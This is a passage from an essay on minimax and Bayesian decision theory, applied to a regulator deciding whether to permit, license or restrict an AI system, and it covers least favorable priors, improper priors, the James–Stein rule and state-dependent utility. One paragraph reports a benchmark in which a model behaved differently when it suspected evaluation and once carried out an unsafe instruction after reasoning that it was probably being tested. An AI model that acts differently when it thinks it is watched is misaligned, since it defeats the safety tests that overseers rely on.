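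A response to Vermeule on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, asks why an agency should make arbitrary decisions at all. It suggests that the agency explain why the evidence cannot settle the matter and then let Congress "flip the coin" by legislating. The post concedes that gridlock in Congress could leave the status quo in place. For an AI system already on sale, the status quo would be Permit.

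Another objection is that the regulator will toss the coin only once, so if the system is dangerous, the loss will be either 10 or 100, never the average of 30.8. But this objection applies equally to the safety test. A regulator that restricts only flagged systems has a 20% chance of permitting a dangerous one, compared with 23% under the lottery. Anyone who accepts Wald's definition of risk has already agreed to average over the test's errors. The difference is political, because officials can defend a test error by saying that they followed the evidence, but they can't defend an unlucky toss that way.

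A regulator would also find it hard to commit to the result. If the coin selected Permit, opponents of release would demand another toss, and a regulator focused on the worst case would be inclined to agree. An AI company deciding whether to release its own system would not have to justify its choice to a court in the same way, but it would be just as tempted to reconsider. It could ask an outside body to run the lottery and enforce the result, as the experimenters did for their subjects.

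If a regulator refuses on principle to draw lots, License remains admissible for it, and choosing it does not commit the regulator to any odds. A critic can still argue that the refusal makes the expected loss higher than necessary in both states. This objection is to the regulator's method and does not depend on how probable danger is.

### Partial measures as mixtures

A decision that affects many people or places need not be the same for all of them. Manski (2025), in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, studies policies that give some members of a population one treatment and the rest another when nobody knows which is better. If harms and benefits were proportional to the number of users, the regulator could permit the system in regions containing 3/13 of its users, restrict it elsewhere, and have a loss of 30.8 in either state. Unlike the lottery's loss, this one is certain, so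 the objection about tossing a coin only once doesn't apply.

Manski considers the objection that society may want to treat people equally, which applies here because some regions would bear the danger or miss the benefits. But a varied policy can produce evidence. Manski has also proposed adaptive diversification, in which the planner adjusts the shares as results come in. A staged release could work this way if the danger appeared among early users before it became widespread.

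People seem more willing to hedge by splitting their holdings than by tossing a coin. In an experiment reported in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), subjects chose how much to hold of securities that would pay off in different states. The main sign of ambiguity aversion was a tendency to hold similar amounts of the securities whose chances of paying off were unknown.

For AI, the weak point is the assumption that harm is proportional to use. Releasing the system to a limited share of users dominates License only if the share is above 5%, which keeps the benign loss below 38, and the release causes less than about 31% of the extra harm of a full release. If a single copy could do all the damage, no partial release would dominate License. Permit would dominate any partial release, because both would bring a loss of 100 in the dangerous state and the partial release would also forgo some benefits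 in the benign one.

If harm instead grows faster than use, a partial release is better than the corresponding lottery. For example, if harm grows with the square of the share of users, releasing the system to 3/13 of them gives a loss of about 14.8 if the system is dangerous, and still 30.8 if it is benign. Greinecker and Kuzmics use similar reasoning for traders who dislike risk, replacing a random purchase with its average amount. In general, if the regulator can set a measure to any strength, and the loss in each state, plotted against strength, is a straight line or curves upwards, the average strength is at least as good as a lottery over different strengths. Every admissible strength then has a supporting prior, and the regulator does not need to randomise.

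A measure that looks like a compromise may still be worse than a mixture. License's loss of 38 in the dangerous state lies between those of Permit and Restrict, but a lottery between those two with the same risk in that state would have a risk of only about 27.6 in the benign state. No prior would support License unless cheaper supervision reduced its benign loss to that level.

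## Checking whether the list of states is infinite or the losses unbounded

If the list of states is finite, a regulator that can randomise has a supporting prior for every admissible rule. But many real lists are infinite: a failure rate can be any number between 0 and 1, a measured quantity may be any number, and for any catastrophe we can describe, we can describe a worse one. With an infinite list, a minimax rule may have no supporting prior, even if the regulator can randomise.

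### Compactness and continuity

Wald's conditions prevent two problems that can arise in the search for a least favorable prior. There is always a sequence of priors whose lowest average risks approach the highest level Nature can force. With finitely many states, some subsequence of these priors converges to a least favorable prior. With infinitely many states, the weight can keep moving to later states. If the first prior puts all its weight on state 1, the second on state 2 and so on, the weight on every state eventually falls to zero, so the limit is not a prior.

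Compactness prevents this drift. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. The failure rates from 0 to 1 inclusive form a compact set, but if we leave out 0, the set is missing an edge and weight can drift towards it.

Continuity keeps risks from jumping when a prior's weight reaches its limit. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and every action has a loss of *s* in each state *s* below 1 and a loss of 0 in state 1. Moving weight towards state 1 brings the average loss as close to 1 as we like, but putting all the weight on state 1 makes it 0. No prior is least favorable, although every rule is optimal under every prior because all rules have the same risk. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (2014) finds the same pattern for measurements of quantum systems, where a continuous loss guarantees a least favorable prior but a bounded, discontinuous loss may not have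 one.

*Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) proves a version of the guarantee that allows some jumps in risk. If the set of states is compact, some rule has a finite maximum risk, and no rule's risk suddenly drops at a state, as it does in the example above, then a least favorable prior exists and every minimax rule is a Bayes rule under it.

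An admissible rule can also have no supporting prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives an example in which someone estimates a failure rate from a single trial, with squared error as the loss. Each state is a number from 0 to 1 that equals the failure rate, except that state 0 has a failure rate of 1. The set of states is compact, but the risks jump at state 0, and no state has a failure rate of zero.

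The rule of always estimating zero is admissible, because any other rule has a higher risk when the true rate is low enough. But no prior supports it, because the best estimate under a prior is the average failure rate given the result of the trial, which is always above zero.

Wald thought that compactness might not be much of a restriction in practice, because people can often limit the states to a bounded range that includes its endpoints. This is reasonable for a measured length or weight, but harder to justify when the conclusion depends on where the range ends.

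### A normal mean without bounds

When a measured quantity *θ* must lie between −*m* and *m*, there is exactly one least favorable prior, however large *m* is. Suppose we remove the bounds, so *θ* can be any number, but keep the single measurement, the normal error with a standard deviation of 1 and the squared-error loss. The simplest estimate is the measurement itself, and its risk is 1 for every *θ*.

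To show that this is minimax, take a normal prior centred on 0 with variance *τ*². The Bayes estimate multiplies the measurement by *τ*²/(1 + *τ*²), and its average risk is

*τ*²/(1 + *τ*²).

The lowest average risk any rule can achieve is 0.5 when the prior variance is 1, 0.9 when it is 9 and 0.99 when it is 99, and it approaches 1 as the variance grows. A rule's highest risk is at least its average risk under each of these priors, so no rule can keep its highest risk below 1.

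No prior reaches 1, however. The sample value has an average risk of 1 under every prior, so a prior that reached 1 would make it a Bayes rule. For a measurement *x*, the Bayes estimate under any prior is

*x* + *f*′(*x*)/*f*(*x*),

where *f* is the probability density of the measurement under that prior and *f*′ is its slope. The second term moves the estimate towards values where measurements are more common. It is zero everywhere only if *f* is constant, and a constant density over an infinite line cannot have a total of 1. The sample value is therefore minimax, but no prior supports it and no least favorable prior exists.

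Some priors come close to supporting the sample value. With a prior standard deviation of 10, its average risk is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, and *θ* has about an 8% chance of being between −1 and 1. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the average risk is about a millionth above the lowest possible, and the chance is about 0.08%. The closer a prior comes to supporting the sample value, the less probability it can give to any fixed range. An observer therefore cannot infer from the choice what probability the chooser gives to *θ* being between −1 and 1.

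### Limits of Bayes rules and improper priors

Statisticians have extended the idea of a Bayes rule to include cases like this. Wald called a rule "Bayes in the wide sense" if, for any margin, however small, its average risk under some prior is within that margin of the lowest possible. The sample value meets this definition. It is also a limit of Bayes rules, because the Bayes estimate for any given measurement approaches the measurement as the normal prior gets wider. Duanmu and Roy's literature review includes a theorem that, for a broad class of estimation problems, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules whose priors each use only finitely many states.

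Another approach is to use an *improper prior*, a set of weights whose total is infinite. For the normal mean, we can give equal weight to all intervals of equal length. If we apply Bayes' theorem as though this were an ordinary prior, we get a normal distribution centred on the measurement, so the best estimate is the measurement itself. Duanmu and Roy credit the statistician Jerome Sacks with calling such a rule a generalised Bayes solution. Always estimating a failure rate of zero is another example, because if the weight at each rate *θ* is 1/*θ*², this rule has a finite total risk and every other rule has an infinite one.

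These extensions offer weaker guarantees than an ordinary prior. A rule with an ordinary supporting prior can be dominated, but no other rule can beat it by a fixed margin in every state. Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, warn that rules derived from improper priors can be beaten by a fixed margin in every state.

### A minimax rule that is dominated

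Suppose someone measures *d* unrelated quantities once each, with independent errors of the same kind, and the loss is the sum of the squared estimation errors. Estimating each quantity by its measured value has a risk of *d* in every state. This rule is minimax for any *d*, by the same argument from ever wider normal priors.

With one quantity, the sample value is also admissible. Suppose another rule dominated it. Risks vary continuously with *θ* in this problem, so the other rule's risk would be lower by at least some fixed amount throughout some interval. Under a normal prior with a large standard deviation *τ*, the probability of that interval is roughly proportional to 1/*τ*, so the other rule's average risk would be lower by an amount that shrinks no faster than 1/*τ*. But no rule's average risk can be more than 1/(1 + *τ*²) below the sample value's, which contradicts this when *τ*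 is large enough.

With *d* quantities, the probability of a fixed region shrinks like 1/*τ*^*d*, while the most that any rule can gain on average is *d*/(1 + *τ*²). If *d* is 3 or more, the probability shrinks faster than the possible gain, so there is no contradiction. (If *d* is 2, both shrink at the same rate. The sample values are still admissible, but the proof needs more carefully chosen priors.)

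In the 1950s, the statistician Charles Stein proved that with three or more quantities the sample values are in fact dominated. A rule that Stein later published with Willard James multiplies every measurement by

1 − (*d* − 2)/*S*,

where *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. If three measurements are 1, 2 and 2, then *S* is 9, the multiplier is 8/9, and the estimates are about 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. The rule's risk is below *d* in every state. When ten quantities are all really zero, its risk is 2, compared with 10 for the sample values. When they are far from zero, the improvement is tiny, so the two rules have the same worst-case limit and both are minimax.

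If the list of states is finite and the chooser can randomise, even a dominated minimax rule has a supporting prior. But no prior supports using the sample values as estimates, even though they are a limit of Bayes rules and the generalised Bayes solution for equal weights. If someone used them for three or more quantities, a critic could point to a better rule without mentioning anyone's odds.

The James–Stein rule reduces the total loss, but for some true values it estimates one of the quantities worse than the sample value does. A chooser who cared about each quantity separately would therefore have a reason to keep the sample values.

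### When there are only a few decisions

A regulator that must permit or restrict a system has only two options, unlike someone estimating a number, who has infinitely many. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, proved that for problems with finitely many decisions, such as hypothesis tests, a least favorable prior exists under a much weaker restriction than compactness.

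For example, suppose the regulator measures a system's safety margin with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Dangerous systems have a margin of 0 or less, benign ones have a margin of 2 or more, and either kind of mistake has a loss of 1. The possible margins are unbounded in both directions. If the regulator permits the system when the measurement is above 1, the risk is about 0.159 at margins of 0 and 2, and lower at every other possible margin.

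This rule is Bayes for a prior that puts half its weight on 0 and half on 2, and its average risk under that prior is also about 0.159. The rule is therefore minimax, and the prior is least favorable. The prior puts no weight on extreme margins because they make the system easier to classify.

Having only two decisions is not always enough. Suppose instead that the safety test either passes a system or gives it a warning numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A benign system passes 90% of the time and gets warning *k* with chance 0.1/2^*k*. There are infinitely many types of dangerous system, and each passes 20% of the time. Type *n* gets each warning *k* below *n* with chance 0.8/2^*k*, gets warning *n* with the remaining chance of 0.8/2^(*n*−1), and never gets a higher warning.

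The regulator wants the best possible chance of permitting a benign system while keeping the chance of permitting a dangerous system of any type to at most 20%. Statisticians call a rule that achieves this a most powerful test. Here that rule is to permit the system only if it passes, which permits 90% of benign systems. Permitting after a warning would use up some of the 20% allowance for the higher types, so the regulator would have to permit less often after a pass, where each percentage point of the allowance lets through far more benign systems.

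No prior supports this test. Suppose a prior gives some weight to the system being benign. Warning 1,000 rules out the first 999 dangerous types. The weights of the types sum to at most 1, so the total weight of the types not ruled out approaches zero as the warning number rises. After a high enough warning, the system is therefore almost certainly benign, and a Bayes rule would permit it. A prior that gives the benign state no weight also fails, because its Bayes rule would never permit a system, even after a pass.

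If the loss is 1 for permitting a dangerous system, 2 for restricting a benign one and 0 for a correct decision, the same test has a risk of 0.2 in every state and is the only minimax rule. The test doesn't minimize expected loss under any prior, so no prior is least favorable.

An observer can still infer that, for practical purposes, the regulator's implicit probability of danger is between 20% and 90%. If a prior assigns all its probability of danger to type 1,000, the test is best except after warnings above 1,000, which are extraordinarily rare. This holds for any total probability of danger in that range. At any probability outside it, the test's average risk exceeds the lowest possible by a fixed amount, however the prior divides its weight among the types. If there were one more dangerous type, with no highest warning, every probability in the range would belong to an exact supporting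 prior.

### Losses without a ceiling

When losses are unbounded, a minimax choice may not imply even approximate odds. Suppose the regulator has no safety test. There is one benign state, and the danger states are numbered *s* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Permitting the system causes a loss of *s* in danger state *s* and 0 in the benign state. Restricting it causes a loss of 10 in every danger state and 40 in the benign state.

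Always restricting is minimax, with a value of 40. Any chance of permitting makes the risk unbounded. With a chance of one in a thousand, for example, the risk is above 1,000 in danger state 1,000,000. Measuring regret instead of loss does not change the choice, because the regret from permitting is also unbounded.

Let *p* be the total probability of danger and *m* the average severity, meaning the average value of *s* if there is danger. Permit then has an average loss of *pm*, and Restrict has an average loss of 40 − 30*p*. Restrict is a Bayes rule if

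*pm* ≥ 40 − 30*p*.

| Total probability of danger | Average severity at which Restrict becomes best | Lowest average risk at that severity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 370 | 37 |
| 1% | 3,970 | 39.7 |
| 0.1% | 39,970 | 39.97 |

The lowest achievable average loss approaches 40 only as the prior makes danger less probable and more severe. It never reaches 40, because Restrict has an average loss of 40 only if the probability of danger is zero, and Permit then has no loss. There is therefore no least favorable prior.

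Always restricting has ordinary supporting priors, unlike the test with numbered warnings. There is one for every positive probability of danger, so the choice doesn't imply any minimum probability above zero. However, the probability of danger multiplied by its average severity must be at least 40 − 30*p*. A critic could reasonably ask whether the expected harm is that large, but could not conclude that the regulator must think danger is likely.

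If no danger state has a loss above *C*, always restricting again requires a minimum probability of danger, which is 40/(*C* + 30). That is 31% if the ceiling is 100, as in the regulator's original problem without a test, 3.9% if it is 1,000, and 0.004% if it is a million. Real losses presumably have some ceiling, as Wald assumed. But a critic who sets it at 1,000 and accuses the regulator of assuming a 3.9% chance of danger has to defend that ceiling, because it does not follow from the regulator's choice.

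Unbounded losses also cause trouble for someone who does use probabilities. Suppose that if there is danger, its severity is 2 with chance 1/2, 4 with chance 1/4, 8 with chance 1/8 and so on, as in the St. Petersburg gamble. The average severity is infinite, so any positive probability of danger supports Restrict. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that with such gambles, a coherent chooser cannot always be indifferent between two gambles that offer the same payoffs with the same chances. This conflicts with the usual theory of expected utility, in which only the payoffs and their chances matter.

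### Infinitesimal and finitely additive priors

Nonstandard analysis, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, adds infinitely large and infinitesimal numbers to the ordinary ones and keeps the usual rules of arithmetic. In a 2021 paper, Duanmu and colleagues used these numbers to give every admissible rule a supporting prior with positive weight on every state.

Their 2022 paper does the same for minimax rules. If a minimax rule's highest risk is finite, its average risk under a least favorable prior of this new kind is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. The proof starts with any finite set of rules and any target below the minimax value. The hyperplane argument for finite lists gives an ordinary prior under which every rule in the set has an average risk above the target. Saturation, a principle of nonstandard analysis, then gives a single prior that works for every rule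 and every such target.

In the problem with unbounded losses, let *K* be an infinitely large whole number. Give danger state *K* a probability of 40/*K*, which is infinitesimal, and give the remaining probability to the benign state. Permit's average loss is *K* × 40/*K* = 40. Restrict's average loss is 40 − 1,200/*K*, which is infinitesimally lower, so this prior supports always restricting.

*Finitely additive* priors are a repair that needs no new numbers. An ordinary prior is countably additive, so the probability of an infinite list of separate states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, is the sum of their individual probabilities. A finitely additive prior must obey this rule only for finite lists. It can give each state a probability of 0 and the whole list a probability of 1, in which case the states after any given number have a total probability of 1.

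An example in the 2022 paper, restated here in whole numbers, shows what this achieves. The chooser and Nature each pick a whole number. The chooser loses 1 if Nature's number is higher, wins 1 if it is lower and gets nothing if they tie. However the chooser randomises, Nature can pick a number that is almost certainly higher, so the minimax value is 1. But if Nature has to announce an ordinary prior first, the chooser can pick a number that almost certainly beats Nature's, making the average loss as close to −1 as the chooser likes, so the minimax theorem fails. Under a finitely additive prior that gives probability 1 to the numbers above any given number, every rule has an average loss of 1, so the maximin and minimax values are equal again.

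Duanmu and colleagues prove that when every rule's risk is bounded, a least favorable finitely additive prior exists, and every minimax rule is a Bayes rule under it. They credit the original theorem to a 1972 paper by David Heath and William Sudderth. The 2021 paper's result for admissible rules also requires the set of rules to be compact, and its conclusion is slightly weaker than the existence of a single supporting prior. For each state and any positive tolerance, there is a finitely additive prior that gives the state positive weight and puts the rule's average risk within that tolerance times the state's weight of the lowest possible.

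When losses are unbounded, these theorems do not cover the rule of always restricting, because Permit's risk has no upper limit. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) drops the upper limit on risk and requires only that losses have a lower limit. It shows that every minimax rule is then a Bayes rule under a least favorable "expectation", which assigns an average to each rule's risks. When risks are unbounded, the probabilities alone may not determine this average. In the regulator's problem, the expectation must give danger a probability of zero and still give Permit an average loss of at least 40. That loss comes from a separate choice about how to average unbounded losses.

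Schervish and colleagues also let the chooser randomise in a finitely additive way. A regulator with unlimited free safety tests could then choose how many to run from a distribution that gives each number a probability of zero. In theory, the regulator's risks would equal those of a perfect test, (10, 0), which no actual number of tests can achieve, but nobody could draw a number from such a distribution.

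### Whether these weights are odds

People usually take odds to indicate which bets a person would accept. Someone who gave danger an infinitesimal probability would accept a penny in exchange for agreeing to pay a million dollars if the system turned out to be dangerous, yet would still restrict the system because its possible losses have no ceiling. An infinitesimal prior therefore supports the choice mathematically, but it does not support the critics' claim that a regulator acts as if danger were fairly probable.

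Improper priors provide some odds but not others. Under equal weights for the normal mean, *θ* is twice as likely to be between 0 and 2 as between 2 and 3. The chance that it is between 0 and 2 is undefined, because the total weight is infinite. After a measurement, the chooser has an ordinary distribution, with about a 68% chance that *θ* is within 1 of the measured value. It would be fair to ask the chooser for odds after the measurement but not before it.

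Finitely additive priors have a stronger claim to represent belief. Stinchcombe (1997) points out in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* that the probabilities Savage derived from a person's preferences are finitely additive and need not be countably additive. Anyone who accepts Savage's theory therefore cannot dismiss a finitely additive prior merely because it is not countably additive.

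Stinchcombe notes that the finite additivity of such a prior can make a person indifferent between an act and another that is better in every state. Suppose someone thinks that every positive whole number has zero probability of being drawn, though one of them certainly will be. A ticket that pays 1/*n* dollars if the number is *n* then has an expected value of zero, so this person would pay nothing for it, even though it is certain to pay something. The person would also give away, for each number, a ticket that pays a dollar if that number is drawn. Exactly one ticket would win, so the person would be certain to lose a dollar.

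A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book*, observe that Savage and Bruno de Finetti, both founders of the theory of personal probability, derived probabilities from principles of rational preference. A defender can reply that this Dutch book requires infinitely many bets, which nobody can place.

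An observer can examine what odds a choice implies without settling that dispute, by checking whether the ordinary priors under which the rule is best or nearly best agree about the probability in question. For the test with numbered warnings, those priors all put the chance of danger somewhere between roughly 20% and 90%, and a critic could use that range in an argument. For the regulator facing unlimited losses, the priors cover every probability of danger above zero, and calling the limiting case an infinitesimal probability does not narrow that range.

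## Checking the losses, the evidence model and the list of states

A regulator that has no safety test and minimises expected loss restricts a system only if the odds of danger are at least 4 to 9. That figure depends on the losses in the regulator's table and on the assumption that the table lists every state. If there is a test, the implied odds also depend on the test's error rates. Wald's theorem takes all of these inputs as given, so a critic who gets one of them wrong can attribute the wrong odds to the regulator even if the arithmetic is correct.

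### Probability and stakes

The odds of 4 to 9 come from the condition 90*p* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), where 90 is the extra loss from permitting a dangerous system and 40 is the extra loss from restricting a benign one. Multiplying both losses in the dangerous state by ten makes Permit's losses (1,000, 0) and Restrict's (100, 40). The condition becomes 900*p* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), and the threshold falls to odds of 4 to 90, a probability of about 4%.

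The decision to restrict shows only that the odds of danger, multiplied by the extra loss from permitting a dangerous system, come to at least 40. A regulator who thinks danger fairly probable and moderately bad could therefore make the same choice as one who thinks it improbable and terrible. If the second regulator's losses when the system is dangerous are ten times the first's, and its odds of danger are a tenth as large, the two will rank every rule the same way.

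In medicine, the same calculation can be used in reverse, to infer the stakes from a probability threshold. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted chance of invasive breast cancer in the next five years is above 1.66%. If that threshold minimises expected loss, leaving a future cancer untreated must be about 59 times as bad as treating someone who would have stayed healthy. This inference is possible because a statistical model supplies the probability. A critic who wants to infer a probability from an AI policy needs to know the stakes first.

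The sizes of the losses matter as well as their order. According to *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024), when the state is only partly known, the best choice can depend on which numbers represent the evaluator's preferences, even if the preferences stay the same. For example, squaring the regulator's four original losses keeps their order but lowers the threshold for restricting from 31% to about 14%.

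### State-dependent utility

Savage's theory, which derives a person's probabilities from their choices among bets, has the same difficulty. The economist Robert Aumann raised a problem case in correspondence with Savage, including the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through the case in detail. In it, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and a decision theorist offers Smith bets to find out what he thinks of her chances.

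Suppose Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. He would be indifferent between winning $1 if it succeeds and winning $2 if it fails. An observer who assumed that money mattered equally to him either way would conclude that he put the chance of success at two thirds.

Smith's bets could also be inconsistent. In one of Baccelli's variations, Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds than on failure, which has a 50% chance, but for a prize of $9 he would rather bet on failure. Savage's axioms rule out this pattern, but they allow the simpler case in which money loses half its value.

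Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof of how far the problem extends. Take a person with prior *p* and any other prior *q*, where both give every state positive weight. If *L*(*s*) is the loss from an action in state *s*, then

*p*(*s*) × *L*(*s*) = *q*(*s*) × [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] × *L*(*s*).

Someone with prior *q* whose losses in each state *s* are *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*) times those of a person with prior *p* has the same expected loss as that person from every action. The two will make the same choices, so data on their choices cannot show which prior is right. Savage got a unique probability only by assuming that the value of a result does not depend on the state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls that assumption a convention because it has no consequences for choice.

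A critic who says that a regulator acts as if the chance of danger were above 31% relies on a similar convention about losses. The regulator can accept the theorem and reply that it thinks danger is less likely than that, but that the consequences would be worse than the critic assumes.

### How a minimax rule responds to higher stakes

Someone who minimises expected loss can offset a tenfold increase in the losses from danger by reducing their odds of danger tenfold. A minimax regulator has no odds to reduce, so its choice changes. With the original losses, it restricts with probability 10/13. After the increase, it always restricts, because Restrict's highest loss is now 100 and any chance of permitting would raise the risk in the dangerous state above that. The least favorable prior probability of danger rises from 4/13 to 1.

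| Losses from danger multiplied by | Threshold for restricting | Minimax chance of restricting | Least favorable chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| 2 | 18% | 91% | 18% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | anything from 10% to 100% |
| 10 | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The least favorable chance of danger falls as the stakes rise, until the multiplier reaches 4, where Restrict has a loss of 40 in both states. Above 4, the only least favorable prior is certainty of danger, as in the cheap-restriction problem, even though only the stakes have changed.

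Minimax regret changes more smoothly. The tenfold increase raises the chance of restricting from 69% to 96%, and the least favorable prior stays equal to the threshold.

Some economists believe that state-dependent utility makes beliefs equally hard to infer under every model of choice, including those based on the worst case, but Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, the alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to this problem. The table makes Baccelli's view plausible. An observer who knew that the regulator was using minimax, and saw it restrict with 91% probability, could infer that its losses from danger were twice those in the original table. The observer would then have learned about the regulator's stakes, but nothing about how probable it thought danger was.

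### When the test's accuracy is uncertain

With the original losses and a test that flags 80% of dangerous systems, priors from 5.3% to 67% support restricting only flagged systems. To see how uncertain that 80% might be, suppose researchers try the test on 100 systems already known to be dangerous, lose the results for 30, and find that the test flagged 60 of the other 70. Manski's method for missing data assumes nothing about the lost results, so it gives a range for the group's detection rate, from 60% if the test flagged none of those 30 systems to 90% if it flagged all of them. Researchers who assume that the lost results resemble the others get a single figure of 86%, but they have to defend that assumption.

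Further studies can narrow the range. In one of Manski's examples, data on three doctors' patients put the probability of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the probability is the same for all three groups, it must be between 50% and 60%. Laboratories could combine their ranges for a safety test in the same way, provided the test works equally well on the systems each of them studies.

If the detection rate is *d* and the test still flags 10% of benign systems, restricting only flagged systems is a Bayes rule when the odds of danger are between 4/(90*d*) and 36/(90(1 − *d*)).

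| Detection rate | Supporting priors for restricting if flagged |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% to 80% |
| 80% | 5.3% to 67% |
| 60% | 6.9% to 50% |
| 10% | 31% only |

At a detection rate of 10%, the test flags dangerous and benign systems equally often, so it is useless and the range shrinks to the threshold for an untested system. The upper ends of the ranges also matter to a critic of a regulator that restricts every system whatever the test result. That regulator must put the chance of danger at 67% or more if the test detects 80% of dangerous systems, but only at 50% or more if it detects 60%. A critic who overestimates the detection rate will therefore overstate the danger the regulator must expect.

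Each state must specify the chance of each observation, so a regulator that does not know the detection rate has to split the dangerous state, for example into one with a rate of 90% and one with a rate of 60%. Restricting if flagged then has risks of 19 and 46 in the two dangerous states and 4 in the benign one. It again has supporting priors, and more of them, because a prior can now divide the probability of danger between the two dangerous states in any proportion. Across these supporting priors, the total probability of danger ranges from 4.7% to 80%.

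For a single test, only the average detection rate under the prior matters, but if the regulator can run the test twice, the spread of possible rates matters too. Suppose rates of 60% and 90% are equally probable, and the two runs are independent given the rate. Both runs will miss a dangerous system 8.5% of the time, compared with 6.25% if the rate is known to be 75%. The figure is higher because a first miss is evidence that the rate is 60%, which makes a second miss more likely.

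A minimax regulator that knows only that the detection rate is between 60% and 90% restricts every flagged system and restricts an unflagged one with probability 7/12. Its highest risk is 25, up from 20 when the rate was known to be 80%. The least favorable prior puts half its weight on the benign state and half on the dangerous state with a detection rate of 60%, so higher rates get no weight. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) criticises minimax for this kind of extreme pessimism when the statistical model may be wrong.

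Dominitz and Manski study planners who estimate a probability from data and act when the estimate passes a threshold. The maximum regret falls to zero as the sample grows if the statistical model has the correct form and the threshold is the right one. If the form is wrong, some regret generally remains however large the sample, and the threshold that would be best with a correct model may not be best.

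For current AI systems, a figure such as 80% would be hard to justify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that, in general, existing tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A system may also behave differently when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares how safely models act in chat and when controlling robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed such a suspicion and in 39% when it did not. That gap does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, and the researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, then carried out the unsafe instruction anyway. But if some systems do behave better when they suspect a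 test, a detection rate measured on systems that cannot recognise tests will be too high for those that can.

### When the action changes the danger

So far, the regulator's decision has not affected whether the system is dangerous. Suppose instead that releasing the system makes a disaster more probable, because more people can misuse it. A disaster has a loss of 100, and restricting the system adds a loss of 20 whatever happens. If the states are "disaster" and "no disaster", the losses are as follows.

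| Action | Loss if disaster | Loss if no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | 0 |
| Restrict | 120 | 20 |

The states are badly chosen, because whether there is a disaster is not settled before the regulator acts. The regulator could therefore have a reason to restrict, even though Permit dominates Restrict on these states.

Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, avoids this by building states from actions and results. The chooser first lists the actions and their possible results, and each state then specifies the result that every action would have. Two actions with two possible results each give four states.

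| State | Permit | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster either way | 100 | 120 |
| Disaster only if permitted | 100 | 20 |
| Disaster only if restricted | 0 | 120 |
| No disaster either way | 0 | 20 |

Neither action dominates the other now. Let *b* be the probability of the second state and *c* the probability of the third. Restricting has the lower average loss when *b* − *c* is at least 0.2. Since *b* − *c* is how much restricting reduces the chance of a disaster, restricting is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by at least 20 percentage points, whether from 25% to 5% or from 95% to 75%. Choosing to restrict therefore implies that the policy has at least this effect, but implies little about how probable a disaster is overall.

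The minimax choice depends on which of the four states the regulator considers possible. If it considers all four possible, it permits the system, because a disaster could happen even under a restriction, which would then only add to the loss. If it is sure that restricting would prevent any disaster, only the second and fourth states remain, and it restricts the system.

The construction also works for uncertain evidence. In Savage's best-known example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. Savage's table has two states, a good egg and a rotten one. Karni notes that there are four states if inspecting the egg in the bowl and in the saucer could give opposite results.

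This makes the list of states longer and harder to check. Adding a third action, such as License, to the disaster problem would double the number of states to eight. And since the regulator can take only one action, nobody will observe what another would have led to. Karni makes the same point about a patient who has surgery at one hospital and cannot find out how it would have gone at another. If the regulator permits the system and there is a disaster, the first two states both remain possible, so a bet on which of them is true could never be settled.

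Bets are also a poor guide to the beliefs of people who can secretly influence the outcome. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a manager whose recommendation can set the chance that a colleague's employee is promoted anywhere from 25% to 75%. Suppose she is neutral about risk. If offered $100 if the promotion goes through, she would support it and value the bet at $75. If offered $100 if it fails, she would oppose it and value that bet at $75 too. An observer who converted both values into odds would get 75% for each of two events that cannot both happen. An AI company betting on the safety of its own system would be in a similar position.

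The economist Jacques Drèze argued that a chooser's ability to affect events allows an observer to separate the chooser's probabilities from state-dependent utilities. Baccelli shows that this ability is not enough in general.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

Karni's method requires a list of possible results, and for advanced AI that list may be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those nobody has yet thought of. It argues that the last group makes AI harder to assess than a new drug, whose possible side effects, such as liver damage, doctors already know how to recognise and measure.

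Their remedy is to turn unimagined events into imagined ones, a few at a time:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency adds the estimates to those for observed events, publishes the result and writes another story.

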